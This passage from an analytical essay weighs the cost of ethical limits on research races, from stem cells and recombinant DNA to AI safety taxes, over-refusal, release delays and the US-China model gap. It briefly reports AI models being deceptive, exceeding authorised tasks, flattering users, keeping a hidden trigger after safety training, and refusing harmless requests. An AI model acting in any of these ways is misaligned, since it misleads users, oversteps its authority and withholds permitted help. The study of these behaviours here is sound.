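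Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who had sat on Bush's bioethics council, said the discovery vindicated the president (*The Beginning of the End of the Stem Cell Wars?*, 2007). Thomson disagreed, writing with Leshner in *Standing in the Way of Stem Cell Research* that the breakthrough had come "despite political restrictions".

Ethical objections helped motivate Yamanaka. He told the New York Times, as quoted in Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Dr. Shinya Yamanaka on Embryos and Little Girls* (2007), that he had looked at an embryo through a microscope and thought of his daughters. "I thought, we can't keep destroying embryos for our research," he said. Scientists often revise such accounts after a success, but the Center for Genetics and Society points out that the introduction to his 2006 paper had already listed ethical controversies first among the reasons for seeking an alternative,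 ahead of the technical ones.

Yamanaka also had scientific reasons for reprogramming adult cells. According to Scientific American's *Turning Back the Cellular Clock*, he wanted cells that a patient's immune system would not reject, and he did not oppose using embryonic cells to save patients. In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency* (2012), he traced the idea to John Gurdon, who showed with frogs in 1962 that the nucleus of a specialised cell still holds the instructions for a whole animal. Someone would probably have looked for a way to reprogram adult cells even if nobody had objected to destroying embryos.

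The case for crediting Bush's policy is weaker still. Yamanaka worked in Japan, where American funding rules didn't apply. He wrote in an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize that Thomson's 1998 discovery had led him further into the field. His team chose its candidate genes from those known to matter in mouse embryonic stem cells, and researchers needed human embryonic cells to check that the new cells behaved correctly. If every country had banned work on human embryos, the substitute might have arrived later. The moral dispute made an alternative more attractive, but the record doesn't show that withholding federal money produced one.

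For premise 2, timing matters as much as motive. Human iPS cells arrived six years after Bush's announcement, too late to count as a substitute "in about the same time". Until then, the substitutes were the older stem cell lines and non-federal funding.

Scientists still disagree about how completely iPS cells can replace embryonic ones. In January 2026 the NIH stopped approving new embryonic lines while it reviewed whether research still needed them (NIH, 2026). It had approved 503 by then, the last in December 2023. Its spending on iPS cells was rising, while spending on embryonic cells had levelled off. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, supported replacing embryonic cells in its *Public Comment* (2026). The ISSCR, an international society of stem cell researchers, replied that iPS cells do not replace embryonic cells and that researchers need embryonic cells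 as a benchmark for them. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biological societies, thought existing embryonic lines were enough for checking new iPS cells but wanted the pause lifted.

Both iPS and embryonic cells have reached patients. JST (2026) reports that Japan conditionally approved two iPS products in March 2026. Treatments made from embryonic cells are in late trials for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy. According to the ISSCR, nearly half of all trials of such treatments in late 2024 were in the United States, so the country did not fall behind at the clinical stage despite having limited its own funding.

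### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1973 American scientists led by Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some biologists feared that the technique, called recombinant DNA, might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria.

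The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, about a third of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger containment for riskier experiments, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into detailed rules that the laboratories it funded had to follow.

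No violation of the 1974 pause is known. British authorities told publicly funded researchers to observe it, and scientists in other countries also observed it. The pause is a poor test of a limit adopted by one country, because America's main competitors stopped too. Even if Soviet biologists ignored it, they were too far behind to gain much in seven months.

The rules that followed slowed some American researchers. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about seven months. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard later wanted to copy the human insulin gene from human tissue. The rules required the highest level of containment for this work, so in September 1978 the group took its materials to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. It discovered that, because of contamination, it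 had copied the rat insulin gene instead.

By then Genentech, a small Californian company that Boyer had co-founded, had won the race by producing human insulin from bacteria in August 1978. Its scientists and their partners at the City of Hope medical centre assembled the human gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from tissue, and synthetic DNA faced lighter rules. American regulators approved the product in 1982, and it was the first medicine made with recombinant DNA. The limit therefore helped decide which American team came first, but the United States still came to dominate the new industry. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, once experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. If it had kept them for decades, the result might have been different.

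### The edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had altered with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year. Scientists in most countries had agreed not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, because any mistake could affect a child for life and pass to later generations. In the United States, Congress has barred regulators since 2015 from considering applications for trials using such embryos.

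He Jiankui wanted to disable the CCR5 gene because people who inherit a particular broken version of it resist most strains of HIV. The fathers in the trial had HIV and the mothers did not. But clinics could already prevent infection at conception by washing the sperm, so the children did not need the edit.

The experiment added very little knowledge. Both twins had new changes to the gene, with untested effects, instead of the natural protective mutation, and one girl seems to have kept a working copy. Different cells in the same embryo also appeared to carry different edits. Chinese scientists had already produced edited monkeys in 2014 and edited human embryos in the laboratory in 2015, without starting a pregnancy. The new result was that edited human embryos could develop into living children, which the work on monkeys had made likely. No journal published the study, so other scientists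 had to judge it from a conference talk and leaked manuscripts.

China prosecuted the scientists who implanted edited human embryos and then tightened its laws, rather than acting like an unconstrained rival that had just gained an advantage. Official guidelines from 2003 already forbade the procedure but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and convicted them of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. A new civil code, in force from 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. A criminal law that took effect the same year punishes implanting edited or cloned human embryos with up to seven years in prison.

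A less notorious Chinese experiment is better evidence that ethical limits slow a country down. In October 2016 doctors in Chengdu gave a lung cancer patient immune cells edited with CRISPR, the first use of the tool in a person. Their hospital's ethics board could approve the trial, whereas a comparable American trial needed federal reviews and did not treat patients until 2019. This gave China a head start of more than two years, although practical problems may explain some of the American delay. Carl June, a scientific adviser to the American trial, predicted a "Sputnik 2.0", a biomedical race between the two countries. Yet the first CRISPR treatment to win approval, in Britain and the United States in late 2023, came from the American company Vertex and its partner CRISPR Therapeutics. It treats inherited blood disorders by editing cells from patients who have consented.

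### When a one-sided limit is expensive

The most expensive of these limits delayed the production of human insulin in Germany. In 1984 the chemical company Hoechst, a leading maker of insulin from animals, applied to produce human insulin with modified bacteria in Frankfurt. Opponents feared an accident, and in 1989 a court stopped the project because Germany had no law permitting such plants. Parliament passed one in 1990, but regular production began only in 1998. The company may have caused some of the delay. Meanwhile, the American company Eli Lilly had been selling its version since 1982, and German patients used imported insulin made by the same method.

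Hoechst had a product that people would buy, foreign competitors ready to sell it, and no way to avoid the rule by finding other funding. These conditions make *g*, the time a rival gains from the limit, long enough to matter commercially. None of them applied to Bush's policy. No treatment was close to sale, most foreign laboratories used the cell lines he had allowed, and rich universities could pay for the rest. American science had perhaps two or three weak years as a result.

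An ethical limit hardly slows a country's research when competitors accept it too, as they did the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, or when breaking it yields little of use, as with the gene-edited babies born in China in 2018. American biologists also had more laboratories and money than anyone else, which made setbacks easier to absorb. The 2001 US limit on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research might have ended such research in a small country with few private donors.

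Withholding public money also affects companies much less than universities. Geron could ignore Bush's policy, which limited only federal funding, but Hoechst had to obey a court ruling. Frontier AI developers are mostly companies spending private money, so a legally binding rule would leave them fewer ways around it than American stem cell scientists had around the funding limits.

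## What safety measures cost AI developers

Safety measures can worsen a model's performance, increase the computing power (compute) needed to train and run it, add staff costs, and delay product releases. Researchers have mostly studied the loss of performance, because anyone with a few chips can measure it on a small model. Delay matters most in a race, but there is far less evidence about it.

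### The alignment tax

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text. Its developer then trains it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. This safety training adjusts the same internal numbers, called parameters, that the model uses for everything else, so it can make the model worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers call the loss the alignment tax or safety tax, and measure it with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions:

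alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training.

If the score stays level or rises, there is no tax, as the definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) makes explicit.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training can make reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, much less capable. One of these models, s1.1-32B, averaged 63% on three tests of mathematics and science, up from 41% before its reasoning training. But that training also raised the share of harmful questions to which it gave harmful answers from 17% to 60%. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals. When each example contained only a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, harmful answers fell below 1%, but the average test score fell to 32%, lower than before the reasoning training. Examples with long reasoning lowered the average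 score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful questions.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, traced part of the tax to interference between skills and tried to remove it. Training proceeds in small steps, and each step changes the parameters in the direction that most reduces the model's errors on the current examples. If that direction overlaps with one that matters for, say, following instructions, a step towards safety damages the other skill. The researchers used 100 to 200 ordinary examples per skill to estimate which direction to protect, and subtracted that part from every safety step. With one protected direction *u* (of length one) and a safety step *g*, the model takes the step

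*g* − (*g*·*u*)*u*,

where *g*·*u* is the distance that *g* moves along *u*. If a step would move the parameters three units along the protected direction and four units at right angles to it, the method keeps the four and drops the three.

This removed almost all of the loss in instruction-following for one model and more than half for another. However, the first model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly further than with ordinary safety training. It also required more compute, lengthening one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

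Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier, while their models were still learning from general text. They added invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure, making up about 1% of the text. A model trained this way chose the bad one of two possible actions in a risky situation 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. Its average score on seven ordinary tests was four percentage points lower, or two points lower if the documents came only near the end of training. Each training run was too expensive to repeat, so part of the drop in test scores may be chance.

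| Source | Model and method | Test | Before, or without | After, or with | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | Average of three reasoning tests | 63.4 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, refusals with long reasoning | Average of three reasoning tests | 63.4 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary safety training | Following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
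| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, protected directions | Following instructions | 67.3 | 57.7 | 9.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary safety training | Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 12.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, protected directions | Following instructions | 64.3 | 64.0 | 0.4 |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B model, documents throughout training | Average of seven tests | 49 | 45 | 4 |

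Other researchers have tried freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or having an existing reasoning model write the safety examples, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers up to June 2025 and concluded that such fixes help but leave a slight loss. *Thomson* (2026), a later project on adapting existing models for countries that want their own AI, moved two models about 75 points on its measure of realignment while their general capability stayed within one point.

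### Why large developers probably pay less

The largest losses come from crude safety training. Huang and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips training their model for safety, after its other training, and mixed in no ordinary examples to preserve its other skills. A commercial developer would notice a 31-point drop and change the training method. OpenAI did so in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Training on human ratings lowered some of the model's test scores, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text.

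Most of the models in the table are also small. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that in earlier research, training on human ratings reduced the performance of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved some test scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, a much larger model, averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before this training and 74.0% after. However, the training made the model worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right.

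Canale also measured how the effort needed for safety changes with model size. In one family of text classifiers, the compute needed to keep attacks from succeeding more than 10% of the time grew in proportion to *N*^0.6, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for defence, which is a smaller share of the compute budget. In chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, correcting false answers took about the same effort at every size.

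Tests on small models may still understate some costs. Canale could not determine the trend for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes tested. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, in which deception is a more serious problem than in a model that can barely plan. The academic tests therefore probably exaggerate the cost of teaching a model to refuse, but they don't show the cost of making a very capable model honest.

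Small losses in capability from safety measures are hard to measure in models of any size. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. In a paper that uses neither, noise may produce a one-point loss or hide a real one.

### Refusing harmless requests

A safety-trained model may refuse a harmless question because it looks dangerous, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Customers notice this problem, known as over-refusal, but tests of mathematics or general knowledge miss it because they seldom trigger refusals. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied over-refusal in four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They made a copy of each model with its refusals disabled, put the same harmless questions to both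 versions in six languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. They defined the safety cost as the share of comparisons that the copy without refusals won.

For most of the models, this loss was larger in other languages than in English. The exception was Qwen3, whose safety-disabled copy won 57% of the comparisons in English but an average of 48% in four other languages, apparently because the safety training had little effect in those languages. Refusals explained most of the differences between languages on the hardest questions but little on the easier ones, because there the safety-trained models often answered but gave less practical detail.

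Over-refusal makes a model less valuable to customers, but it does not necessarily make the developer less capable, because the company can use a version without the refusals in its own research. Over-refusal is a bigger disadvantage if winning the race means supplying the model the rest of the world builds on. Most people do not speak English, and a rival whose model answers them more fully could attract them.

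### What Moonshot gave up

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model of that size, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, to avoid extending what freely available models could do.

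According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot unintentionally taught its model to hack through security-related text in the general training data and security exercises at a later stage. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the removed material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The released model therefore failed twice as many tasks, though it still far outperformed the previous model, K3, which solved 33.3%.

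The loss seems to have been mostly limited to hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot gave no coding score for the version without the cuts, so the released model may have lost a few points in coding too.

Even a safety measure that weakens only the forbidden skill can change who leads in that skill. Moonshot reported that an open model from its rival DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, so the cuts put Moonshot behind DeepSeek when it would otherwise have been ahead. A government that wanted the best open model for attacking computers, or for finding flaws in its own, would have had a reason to prefer DeepSeek's. But Moonshot adopted this limit voluntarily, even though it is one of the Chinese companies that Americans fear will ignore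 such limits.

### Compute and money

Filtering training data takes little compute. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text that could help people make biological weapons, and the filtering used less than 1% of the compute for training the model. Training on the documents that Tice and colleagues added also took little compute. Each of their training runs took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one advanced chip, so 1% more text adds roughly 200 hours, not counting the compute used to write the documents.

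Screening a model's conversations can cost more, because the developer pays for it with every answer. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When it tested them in early 2025, they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 it described a version that added about 1%, because every conversation gets a check that uses little compute and only suspicious ones get a more intensive check. A developer with millions of customers has a strong reason to find such savings, so the initial cost of a safety measure is a poor guide to what it will cost later.

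In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of legal rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The leading American bills would have required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test their models for abilities such as building biological weapons. Two non-profits already ran similar tests on annual budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company, which is 0.1 percent of $25 billion, the likely minimum cost of training OpenAI's next major model.

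People working at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested that together these would add about 1% to costs. He added another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times larger than China's best, a 2% increase in cost would mean a model about 9.8 times larger instead.

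Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, so the 2% equals three to six days. He admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that such rules could accumulate. Ten rules that each added 10% to the cost of training would double that cost and halve the compute advantage, a loss of roughly four to seven months. He thinks America would lose more of its lead than that by selling China its best chips.

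The Center for AI Policy's earlier *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) also estimated a low cost, putting mandatory testing before release at under 0.5% of upfront training costs and predicting that this share would shrink as training became more expensive. Both estimates come from supporters of regulation and cover fairly mild rules. Neither applies to a pause of several months, which would cost far more.

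### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, accepts most of Alexander's facts but not his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that Alexander's calculation works only if safety staff can do their job without affecting anyone else's. In a real company, a review makes other people wait and change their plans. Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his view slows the business by much more than that. He adds that compliance work may put off gifted young recruits, and that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

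Small delays could matter a great deal because they recur. If reviews made all of a laboratory's research 5% slower, the laboratory would lose about 18 days every year, whereas a one-time addition of five days to training would delay it by only five days in total. Krishnan thinks speed would matter most if AI began to improve itself, since a few weeks might then decide a close race.

His objection goes further than his evidence, since he gives no figure for the slowdown at Facebook and grants that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. Alexander's 1% also allowed for some friction, because it was ten times the direct cost of testing. But that multiplier came from private conversations, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. A company could do so by recording how long its projects wait for safety approval and whether staff can do other useful work in the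 meantime.

The two agree that costs depend on whom a rule affects. Alexander worries more about Colorado's 2024 AI law, which as written required organisations that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. A trillion-dollar company can handle the paperwork, but a school or a small business may decide not to use AI at all. Such a rule might slow the spread of American models through the economy without making them any less capable.

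### Delayed releases

In a recent example of delay, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported that September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so customers waited perhaps a month or so longer than planned for a new model.

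The delay to OpenAI's research was probably shorter than that month, because its staff could keep using what they had learned from the shelved model. Not all of the month can be attributed to ethical constraints either, since no business wants an assistant that deceives it or does things it never authorised.

An older case gives more support to the view that a developer loses ground to rivals by waiting. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, but kept it private for more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had about 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. Both companies were American, so different political systems cannot explain the result. Anthropic might not have matched ChatGPT's success even if it had gone first, but it gave up the chance by waiting,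 and ChatGPT kept a far larger public audience for years. Anthropic still went on to build models as capable as OpenAI's.

OpenAI also delayed a release in those months. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then worked on safety and reliability for about half a year before releasing it in March 2023. No competitor released a better model in the meantime. The two cases differ mainly in how close the nearest rival was to a finished product, and outsiders could not have known that at the time.

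Skipping a check can also waste time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. This counts against the claim that ethical constraints slow development, since OpenAI had the product sooner but it did not work well enough to keep.

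### What developers get back

Some safety spending also improves the product. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human ratings, the people comparing its answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training therefore improved performance on users' own tasks. Krishnan similarly says that much safety work is ordinary engineering, needed to make a model do what people ask. Such work is not a cost of ethical constraint.

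Safety measures may plausibly increase customer trust, but there is little evidence that they do. The Center for AI Policy argues that testing before release would make businesses more willing to adopt AI and so help the economy grow. But trust could also come from a good track record or a contract that makes the developer pay for mistakes, and a customer may never read a safety report.

Safety may help a company recruit, contrary to Krishnan's worry. A reader who knew many AI researchers replied that most wanted to build advanced AI with some care, and that many had ended up at Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, so concern for safety was not the only attraction.

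Alexander suggests that safety rules could even extend the American lead. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers report how they protect their models from theft, and a stolen model would save a foreign rival the cost of training its own. Krishnan answers that the companies already guard their models closely and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them. If he is right, the rule adds little to what the companies would do anyway.

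### Safety grades and capability

If safety work were a heavy burden, we would expect the most careful developers to have the weakest models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

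The companies with the best grades also had the best models about a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 and that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Google is the third company with models at the frontier.

Money and compute could explain both rankings. A rich company can afford both a large safety team and the chips to train a strong model, and a strong model brings in revenue to pay for more of each. The Chinese companies are short of advanced chips. The grades also reward companies for publishing their policies, so a company can raise its grade at very little cost by describing what it already does.

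Meta and xAI allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because both are American and have spent heavily on chips. Both have weaker safety grades, but neither leads. They may trail because they started later, lost important staff or chose the wrong methods, and either might have done even worse with more safety work. The comparison is enough to reject the idea that neglecting safety reliably puts a company ahead, but not to estimate how far ahead Anthropic would be if it had spent its safety budget on something else.

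Moonshot's test avoids these problems because it compared two versions of the same model, trained by the same company with the same chips. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison. Their reports would be most informative if they included scores for general coding and reasoning as well as for the skill they had tried to remove.

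## The gap between American and Chinese AI and how much delay it can absorb

Premise 4, that the difference is large enough to decide the race, depends first on the size of the American lead. Recent estimates range from little more than a month to over a year.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its combined benchmark index since 2023. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models had trailed them by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

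The US government's estimate is similar. In April 2026 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The difference came from the choice of tests. On problems from a mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training for it, deliberately or not. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

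To turn scores into months, CAISI treated the models like students taking the same exam. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI used all the results to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty, on a scale where a model solves a task half the time if the two are equal. It then compared the trends among the best American and the best Chinese models. Tasks that every model solves hardly affect the estimates, so near-perfect scores in mathematics do little to narrow the estimated gap.

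Stanford University's AI Index put the gap in early 2026 at 2.7%, but this is a difference in ratings, not in time. It comes from a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top models are rated about 1,500, so 2.7% is roughly 40 points, which means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The figure is good evidence that customers would notice little difference, but weak evidence about the hardest tasks, because many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well.

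The estimates diverged further in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from the few results available. Epoch AI had found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lagged the best closed ones by a similar four months on average in the first months of 2026. The gap may therefore have narrowed a little since 2025.

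Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The American frontier had also advanced, with the record on Epoch AI's index rising from about 160 for the best public model in June to 174 in November.

All these gaps measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The lead that matters here is the time China needs to reach America's present capability, which nobody can observe yet. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Projecting the Chinese trend forward, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it about 11 months after that release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. That is about twice the backward-looking gap. The estimate depends on a trend that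 one good Chinese model could break, so seven months is a reasonable middle figure but not a precise one.

### Chips and computing power

Most explanations of the gap begin with compute. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" and that a shortage of compute limits their ability to keep up. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) had similarly told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding such views on faith and ignoring contrary evidence.

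Epoch AI's data only partly support Anthropic. By its estimates, OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored about five points lower. But xAI used about 120 times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored only two points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking. The American figures are speculative and leave out the compute that companies spend on experiments and on serving customers. Still, they suggest that a follower can get close with far fewer chips, perhaps because it already knows which methods work.

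The American government has been tightening the supply of advanced chips to Chinese developers, who had been able to use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That would delay each release by about six months, more than any waiting period that American politicians or executives have seriously proposed for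 their own companies. This is a worst case, because the American government may grant some licences and Chinese companies can also buy domestic chips.

### Distillation

Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses its answers as training examples, or asks it to grade the weaker model's answers. This saves the follower some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap this way without permission.

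The size of the effect is unknown. According to scaling01, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips and weaker models to help them. Distillation could explain this, but so could the general advantage of following a leader, or a focus on the skills the index measures. American companies officially bar Chinese users, but Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that Chinese researchers reach American models through foreign proxies and that their government implicitly tolerates it.

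### Limits on Chinese developers

Officials could easily adapt China's pre-release reviews, which now control content, to also check for dangerous abilities, according to Tech Policy Press. China is also moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. That would limit use and weaken Chinese companies' main advantage abroad, which is that anyone can download their models.

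The content rules seem to have done little harm to the models' abilities. AEI's *Our AI Race With China* describes a European study in which researchers removed the censorship from a DeepSeek model and found that it answered freely on every topic Beijing had tried to suppress. The training had apparently left the model's knowledge intact and taught it to withhold some of it. Censorship may still take up developers' time and delay releases, which an experiment on a finished model can't detect.

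Some Chinese companies limit themselves, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. Goals also differ. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool throughout the economy, not to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people. DeepSeek's founder, however, has named AGI as his goal. Still, if Chan is right about policymakers, part of the gap reflects what Beijing chose to fund.

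Little of this evidence connects the gap to ethics. The closest thing to an estimate is a guess by scaling01 that American companies test their models more thoroughly before release, which could make the public gap look about a month shorter than the real one. On that view, safety testing reduces the United States' lead by roughly a seventh. Nobody seems to have measured the figure, and a one-month effect would be hard to separate from the effects of differences in chips and money.

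### How much delay a lead can absorb

A simple formula shows what repeated safety delays could do to the lead:

remaining lead = *L* − *n* × *d* × (1 − *s*).

Here *L* is the lead in months, *n* is the number of model generations, and *d* is the delay that safety adds to each one. The share of that delay that also slows a follower that copies the leader is *s*. It is 0 if the follower works independently and 1 if the follower can advance only by copying, in which case the lead never shrinks.

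Suppose the United States begins seven months ahead and delays three model generations in a row by two months each. If none of the delay passes on to China (*s* = 0), the lead shrinks to 7 − 6 = 1 month. If half of it does (*s* = 0.5), the lead shrinks to 7 − 3 = 4 months.

| Delay per generation | Lead left if *s* = 0 | Lead left if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5.5 months | 6.25 months |
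| Two months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Three months | −2 months (China ahead) | 2.5 months |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The starting lead matters as much as the delay. If the lead is 11 months, as the forward-looking estimate suggests, the United States stays two months ahead even after three three-month delays. If the lead is five months, three two-month delays put China ahead when *s* is 0.

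The formula leaves out anything else that slows China. If the new chip rule added two months to each Chinese generation, it would cancel a two-month American delay. The formula also omits the time a company saves by not having to withdraw a bad model. Finally, it holds *s* constant, although *s* must fall as the follower gets closer, because a company that has caught up has nothing left to copy.

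The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defends a high value of *s*. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The more China depends on copying, the less it gains from an American delay, so it is hard to hold both that China stays close by copying and that it would race ahead if America slowed down. Nobody has measured *s*, however, and Chinese laboratories that publish their own methods and train very large models are clearly doing more than copying.

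### What race models assume

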